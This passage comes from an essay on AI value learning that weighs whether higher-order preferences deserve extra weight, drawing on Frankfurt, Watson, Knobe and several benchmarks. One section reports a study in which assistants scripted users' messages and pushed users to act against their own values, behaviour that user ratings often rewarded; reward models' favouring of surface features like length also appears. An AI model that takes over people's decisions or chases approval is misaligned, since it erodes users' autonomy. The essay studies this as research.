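De Font-Reaulx makes a good case for representing reasons, but a weaker one for hand-designed parts, since a large model could learn such connections from text, where people constantly explain why they want things. The method also makes an assumption about people's planner, that they reason fairly well from ends to means. De Font-Reaulx ends with the unsolved problem of whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly think it is harmless. If Ana thought that smoking raised her risk of illness by only 2.5 percentage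 points, its value to her would be +4. The AI can use the structure to find her mistake, but not to decide whether to act on the corrected figure.

### What language models picked up

Large language models are the obvious test of Steiner's prediction, since they learn from human writing and have few designed parts. The most relevant published tests used models from 2024 and 2025. AI has advanced a lot since then, so the scores are outdated, but the test designs are still useful.

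*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models infer the value behind a person's choices or only the surface features of what was chosen. For example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. A good assistant should recommend other doctors who take time to explain, not just other family doctors.

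The researchers built thousands of such cases. A model first saw 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always preferred, say, an AI agent that was just and formal to one that was loyal and informal. It then had to predict the user's choice between a just, informal agent and a loyal, formal one. Choosing at random would follow the value half the time. The nine models followed it 30 percent of the time on average, and every model was below half. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and extra examples made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 percent, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33 percent.

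This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem on a small scale. The examples fit a user who cares about justice and one who likes formality equally well, so the models made no logical error by choosing formality. Most people would probably expect a moral value to matter more than a tone of voice. The researchers didn't measure this, because people in their checks already knew which value the user held when they predicted a choice. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe deep values as second-order desires in Frankfurt's sense. This uses the term loosely, because a preference for just agents is about agents, not about one's own preferences.

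The models in this test learned only from examples in the prompt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found a similar weakness in reward models, which learn from much larger sets of human comparisons. Surface features such as length correlated positively with the trained models' preferences (+0.36) but slightly negatively with people's own (−0.12).

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise inner conflict from a description. It contains 345 real or realistic dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, with 11 characters written for each. In one dilemma, a bank cashier will lose her job over a mistake unless the bank takes the money back from a customer's account without asking. One character cares only about protecting colleagues, another cares equally about colleagues and the customer's consent, and others change their minds. The models judged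 whether each character would find the action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 14 models. A random guess would be right about 33 percent of the time.

| Model | Equally torn | Torn, but one value wins | Newly torn after a change | Challenged, but unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 63 | 85 | 68 | 61 |
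| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51 | 95 | 51 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 95 | 60 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12 | 97 | 37 | 87 |

The models did very well on characters with a clear priority, but often gave a definite answer for characters who had none. Some of their written reasoning went back and forth between the two values and then ended in a plain "no". Two people who answered the questions for 50 of the dilemmas were right 92.8 percent of the time overall, compared with 88.9 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model.

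Lee and colleagues also report that models struggle with changing values. For characters who had become torn, GPT-5 identified their earlier views correctly 98 percent of the time and their current views 60 percent of the time. The correct answer for their current views was "ambiguous", so part of this drop may come from the models' trouble with ambivalence. When a character faced a challenge and kept the same view, GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 4 points.

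An assistant like this would be a poor judge of whether Ana had made up her mind. It might read a fair account of both her conversations and still tell her that she wanted to quit. However, the test spelled out the characters' values, so it doesn't show whether a model could infer a conflict from thirty days of smoking records.

Models can also infer preferences that aren't there. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of behaviour that logically revealed nothing about people's preferences, but both models were swayed as if it did. The models also showed loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, when the prompt called it a bias. The stronger the bias in a scientific report they had read, the stronger it was in their own answers. So a model can copy a mistake even when told it is one, which is the difficulty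 Christiano described.

### An experiment that could decide

Designers can take a middle course between building the structure by hand and leaving it all to the model. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let a language model propose the parts. They start from the observation that any two options differ in countless ways. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably prefers small classes rather than names that come earlier in the alphabet, but nothing in a standard preference model favours one explanation over the other.

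In one study, researchers prompted a language model to give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then to condense those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. A second model then learned each person's preferences along those dimensions only. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, this method predicted new choices better than a version with random dimensions. Letting people correct the model's stated conclusions about them improved the predictions further. The results suggest that some structure is better than none and that people needn't design it themselves. But the dimensions describe options, and none of them represents a temptation or a preference about a preference.

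A decisive experiment would compare the approaches on people with real inner conflicts. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who are trying to change a habit, and record what they choose, say and pay for over a month. Three systems would learn from the same records: a large model trained only to predict, the same model with parts that researchers designed to represent temptation and higher-order preferences, and the same model with parts it proposed itself.

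The test should use situations in which the rival explanations predict different choices, as in the Deep Value Benchmark. The researchers might offer Ana a box that locks her cigarettes away until Monday, an evening with the same friends in a smoke-free restaurant, or treatment for her craving during a month when she can't smoke anyway. A rational smoker would refuse the box, but a tempted quitter might pay for it. Only someone who objects to the craving itself would want the treatment.

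Each system would predict what people choose and which choices they later endorse when the researchers ask them privately, several times and in different settings. The systems should give no advice during the study, so that they can't create the preferences they are predicting. Shah and colleagues could check the inferred rewards because they had written the true ones. Nobody can check Ana's values that way, so the study has to rely on what she repeatedly endorses, and treating that as the right answer is a normative assumption.

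If the plain model predicted endorsement as well as the other two, designers could leave the structure out. If the designed parts helped small models but their advantage disappeared in larger ones, Steiner's comparison with image recognition would hold. The case for built-in structure would be strongest if the plain model predicted choices best and endorsement worst, and the gap didn't close as the models grew.

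## Whether higher-order preferences deserve more weight

Checking an AI's inferences against what people later endorse assumes that approval of a desire counts for more than the desire itself. Many of the proposals for Ana make a similar assumption. If it is right, an AI can use her statement that she wants not to want cigarettes to decide which side of her conflict to take, but if it is wrong, the statement is only evidence of one more desire.

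### Frankfurt's reason and the regress

Frankfurt's 1971 essay gives a reason for assuming that higher-order preferences deserve more weight. Frankfurt thinks that when an unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to win, he identifies with that desire, making it more truly his own, and withdraws from the craving. If the craving then wins, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict can't say this, because he doesn't care which desire wins.

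In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson replied that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of contenders without giving any of them a special place. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, and not care which of them won. Appealing to a third-order desire to settle the matter raises the same question about that desire, and so on without end.

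This regress is a practical problem for a value learner. Suppose Ana wants a cigarette, wants not to want it, and also wishes she could stop minding that she wants it. An AI that always sided with the highest-order preference would treat her differently depending on how many levels it asked about. If it asked about two, it would help her quit, but if it asked about three, it might tell her to relax.

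Frankfurt foresaw the regress and wrote that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, because the commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary if being decisive only means refusing to go any higher. Adrian Piper similarly argued that we can't settle whether a question remains just by deciding that none does. If someone stops asking because she is tired, for example, that gives no authority to the desire she had reached.

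Frankfurt took up the problem again in a 1987 essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, which Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014) cite in *Desires and Beliefs* as a further development of his idea. He compares making a commitment to checking a sum. Someone might stop checking because she is bored, or because she is confident that every further check would give the same answer. Stopping for the second reason isn't arbitrary, even though she could have gone on. In the same way, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind.

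This reply is better, but it makes a desire's authority depend more on the absence of reservations than on the desire's level. A person can be wholehearted about a first-order desire, as someone who loves their children usually is. The comparison with arithmetic also makes the reply look stronger than it is. A sum has a correct answer that the checks can detect, while Ana might feel sure only because nobody has put the other side to her. The reply helps least with people who are still in conflict, because they still have reservations.

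### What a person values

Watson's own account separates what a person values from what moves them. To value something is to think it good or worth doing. A losing squash player may suddenly want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket, but he sees nothing good in it. Watson says the player doesn't give this desire even a small positive weight when he compares his options. By contrast, a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him can still think that sex has value and count giving it up as a loss.

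Ana could be like either of them. If she sees nothing good in smoking, an AI that leaves out the cigarettes doesn't deprive her of anything she values, although the craving may still be unpleasant. If she values smoking but values her health more, she does lose something she values, and the AI has a reason to look for a substitute.

Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that produce their all-things-considered judgements, from their motivational system, the considerations that move them to act. He holds that people are free to the extent that their valuational system determines what they do. He also thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should win. If Ana judges that her health matters more than the pleasure of smoking, the same reasons lead her to want her desire to abstain to prevail.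 This second-order volition follows from her judgement and gets its authority from it. On this view, an AI should treat a higher-order preference as a sign of what Ana values, and try to find out her reasons.

Watson also notes that a desire can affect someone's judgement while it lasts, so that they think its object worthwhile only when they want it. What Ana tells her friends is therefore better evidence of her values if she still believes it the next morning. She may even value the craving. Watson observes that we value eating partly because we get hungry, and would feel that we had lost something if we lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hunger. Some smokers may feel the same way about their craving for tobacco.

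Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that they would state, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as defining a good and defensible life. Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that we can still ask for reasons to trust those principles over desire. Without such reasons, Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. Watson also accepts that a person's values may contain conflicts that nothing can resolve. If Ana's judgements in the surgery and the bar are both cool and sincere, his account gives no way to choose between them.

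### When the higher-order preference looks worse

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft. As Jim talks about being free, Huck feels more and more guilty, and sets off in a canoe to report him. But when he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he finds he can't do it. He tells them the man on his raft is white, and afterwards blames himself for being weak.

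*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, discusses the episode. Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong. He has principles and arguments on one side and only his sympathy for Jim on the other, and Bennett thinks the sympathy is the better guide. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, who recognised that mass murder would arouse sympathy and insisted that his men overcome it. Bennett accepts that sympathy can mislead people too, but wants them to check their principles against it.

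Huck's belief that he should report Jim is about an action, but his wish for the resolve to act on it is a higher-order preference. A learner that always sided with the higher order would therefore help him turn Jim in. A learner that followed Watson's definition of values would probably do the same, since in a cool moment Huck would state the principle he was taught. The case shows that a higher-order preference can't by itself justify what someone does to another person, though it shows less about what is good for Huck.

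A higher-order preference can harm the person who has it. A man who grew up in a community that regards dancing as shameful might love to dance, harm nobody by it, and still wish he didn't want to. An AI that always sided with his higher-order preference would stop recommending music and never mention the dance class nearby. This would keep him from the experiences most likely to change his mind, so the AI's deference might prolong his shame.

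Watson's distinction helps if Ben feels ashamed of dancing but thinks it is fine. Watson points out that people can feel guilty because of how they grew up while judging that they have done nothing wrong, and he counts such guilt as no more a part of their values than a craving is. On this view, Ben's values favour dancing despite his shame, though they wouldn't if he sincerely believed that dancing was wrong.

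Correcting Ben's factual beliefs may not be enough either. Perhaps he thinks dancing leads to ruin, and would lose his shame if he learned that it doesn't. But he may know all the facts and still think dancing is wrong. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that, on Hume's view, full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, even a self-destructive one. Gabriel also warns that people with few opportunities may come to want less than they otherwise would. Higher-order preferences could adapt in the same way, and Ben could become proud of resisting something he never had the chance to enjoy.

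A learner should therefore check where a higher-order preference came from and whether the person would still hold it after considering other people's views. It can't just assume that shame is a mistake, because an addict's shame may be well founded. Huck and Ben are also persuasive examples partly because most readers already think that slavery is evil and dancing is harmless. If Ben had a violent temper and wished he were gentle, the same readers would side with his higher-order preference. They may be judging which desire is better, regardless of its level.

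### Where observers put the true self

In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked 130 people about characters who had changed, such as a neglectful father who became a good one. Participants said whether the new behaviour came from the character's "true self", the deepest part of the character's being, or from a "surface self" learned from society. They attributed changes for the better to the true self more often than changes for the worse.

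A second study, with 201 people, found that the answers depended on the observer's own morals. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes towards their own side's values. The third study was closest to Ana's situation, because it described men whose beliefs and feelings conflicted. One was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong, and another accepted homosexuality but had negative feelings about it. Observers tended to see the true self in whichever they agreed with, the belief or the feeling.

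The first two results have held up. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. They measured the effects by partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in answers that a factor explains once other factors are set aside. The effect for the choice between true and surface self in the first study was 0.20, about half the original 0.39. The effect of politics was 0.35, up from 0.04. They did not repeat the third study.

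In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) applies this research to Frankfurt's addict. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving isn't part of her true self. In a second version, she has an aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because all her friends use the drug. She rejects the aversion just as firmly, but people tend to think it is part of her true self.

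Knobe then considers a case in which neither desire is morally better. Sandra, a student, strongly wants to study one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should study another. Knobe reports that in morally neutral cases like this, most people see the unreflective desire as closer to the person's true self. *Deciding to be authentic* tests the related idea that people recommend intuition over deliberation when a choice should express who someone is, and also considers whether they do so to signal commitment.

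Most people could be wrong about which desire an AI should serve, so none of this settles that question. But it matters a great deal if human judges provide the training data. Suppose a developer pays people to read about Ana and label what she really wants. Of the labellers who disapprove of smoking, 90 percent say she really wants to quit, compared with 40 percent of those who don't mind it. If 70 of 100 labellers disapprove, 75 will say she wants to quit. If only 30 disapprove, 55 will. Ana is the same in both cases, but an AI trained on the first set of labels would be much more confident about overruling her.

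Asking a different question may not remove the problem. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) report in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that observers' moral judgements also affect what they think a person values, whether they think the person is happy, and whether they see weakness of will. An AI that shops for Ana would need labels of this last kind to learn whether her smoking is weakness of will.

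Developers could check for this by reversing the cases, as Knobe does. They could describe one person who craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't, and another who dislikes them and wishes she enjoyed smoking with her friends. A labeller who says both really want to avoid cigarettes is probably reporting their own view of smoking. The donut-shop experiments could use the same check, because the walker's apparent plan was to eat at the healthier place. We don't know whether the judges would have seen temptation as readily in someone who set out for donuts and ended up with a salad.

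### Ideal articles and regretted messages

It would be better to ask the people whose desires are in conflict. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then used the answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference.

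In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 posts about articles. The system then recommended one of ten further articles, choosing at random the one it predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or any of the ten. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who would have preferred not to. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed:

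| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

An AI trained on clicks or enjoyment would have chosen the articles that left people feeling less well off. This is good evidence that asking people about their ideals adds information that their behaviour leaves out. The experiment was large, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance.

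However, participants who got the ideal recommendations gave up little of what they actually wanted. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the system on the people who had supplied the training data, the ideal recommendations scored about 15 points higher on ideal preference, on a 100-point scale, and only about 4 points lower on actual preference. The ideal articles might have done worse if they had been much less appealing.

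The outcomes also don't provide a neutral standard. Participants who thought they ought to read about personal finance would probably say afterwards that it had made them better off, whether or not it had. Ben might likewise say that an evening without dancing had left him better off. Recommendations based on actual preferences did better on enjoyment, so the overall verdict depends on which outcome we use to judge a recommendation.

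*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people say in conversations with Claude when they come to regret a choice. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because the user let Claude script every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

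They also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. But ratings were well below average where the transcript showed that users had acted against their own values. The evidence was often that users said they regretted what they had done. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

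These ratings show that approval can be a poor guide to what people will later endorse. Training a model on them might reward it for taking over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own reward models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such behaviour. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering responses.

The evidence about regret is thinner. The researchers could see regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, and they used signs of regret to help define the group with low ratings. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly expressed no regret and gave higher ratings than average, so a lack of regret doesn't show that an interaction went well. Regret also doesn't consistently support reflection over impulse. Some users followed a carefully worded plan despite a feeling against it, and later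 wished they had trusted their intuition.

People also differ in whether they are glad to have resisted a temptation or given in to it. *True to which self?* reports nine main studies and two pilots on such choices, with 3,264 participants in all. The more people relied on reason instead of feelings, the more satisfied they were with restraint. An AI that gave everyone's higher-order preferences the same extra weight would therefore suit some people better than others. It also can't rely only on what people say about themselves. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often can't explain their intuitive choices, and recommends using their stated preferences alongside their behaviour.

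### Evidence and authority

Higher-order preferences might deserve more weight for two reasons. They might be evidence about what is good for a person, as a friend's advice or a medical test can be. Or they might have authority over the person's other desires, so that an AI should follow them even when it has good evidence that something else would be better for the person.

If higher-order preferences are evidence of what is good for a person, their weight should depend on how reliable they are. Suppose an AI starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that quitting smoking would be good for Ana. If 60 percent of smokers who would benefit from quitting wish they didn't want to smoke, and 20 percent of other smokers do, learning that Ana has this wish raises the probability to 75 percent. Now suppose Ben wishes he didn't want to dance, but lives in a community where nearly everyone learns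 to be ashamed of dancing. If 60 percent of those who would benefit from giving it up have this wish, and so do 50 percent of those who wouldn't, learning of Ben's wish raises the probability that he would benefit only from 50 to about 55 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how the same kind of wish can be much stronger evidence from one person than from another.

The studies partly support this first claim. Khambatta and colleagues found that ideal preferences predict something that clicks don't, at least for news articles and over a few minutes. Sharma and colleagues found that immediate approval can mislead, although they didn't measure higher-order preferences directly. Neither study followed people for months or compared people whose ideals came from reflection with those whose ideals came from shame.

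No such study could establish that higher-order preferences have more authority. An experiment can show that people who follow their ideals are happier, healthier or less regretful, but someone has to decide that these outcomes matter more than enjoyment. Gabriel points out that we can't work out what we ought to do only by studying what people do or believe. He doubts that the preferences people reveal in their behaviour have any authority over what an AI should do, and we can also ask whether the preferences they express on reflection have any.

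The two claims have different implications for the pill at the research station. Ana's craving there affects nothing she does and isn't unpleasant. Suppose the AI also knows that removing it would never affect her health or happiness. If her wish to be rid of the craving matters only as evidence of such benefits, it gives the AI no reason to order the pill. If the wish has authority, it is a reason in itself. Measuring Ana's wellbeing couldn't show which claim is right, because her wellbeing is the same with or without the craving.

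Ana is entitled to decide what kind of person she becomes, which is a good reason to order the pill if she asks for it. But this doesn't give her higher-order preferences special authority, because she is equally entitled to decide what she eats. Her entitlement to decide also supports obeying her if she tells the AI never to buy cigarettes, which is an instruction about the AI's behaviour and not a preference about her own desires. A designer can therefore respect her decisions without a rule that higher-order preferences take priority.

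In Armstrong's framework, higher-order preferences adjust the weights of other preferences but don't always override them. The framework fits the evidence claim well if the size of the adjustment reflects how reliable each preference is. An AI could then give Ana's wish to quit more weight if she had held it for years, in different company, and for reasons she could explain. It could mention the dance class to Ben once and let him decide whether to go.
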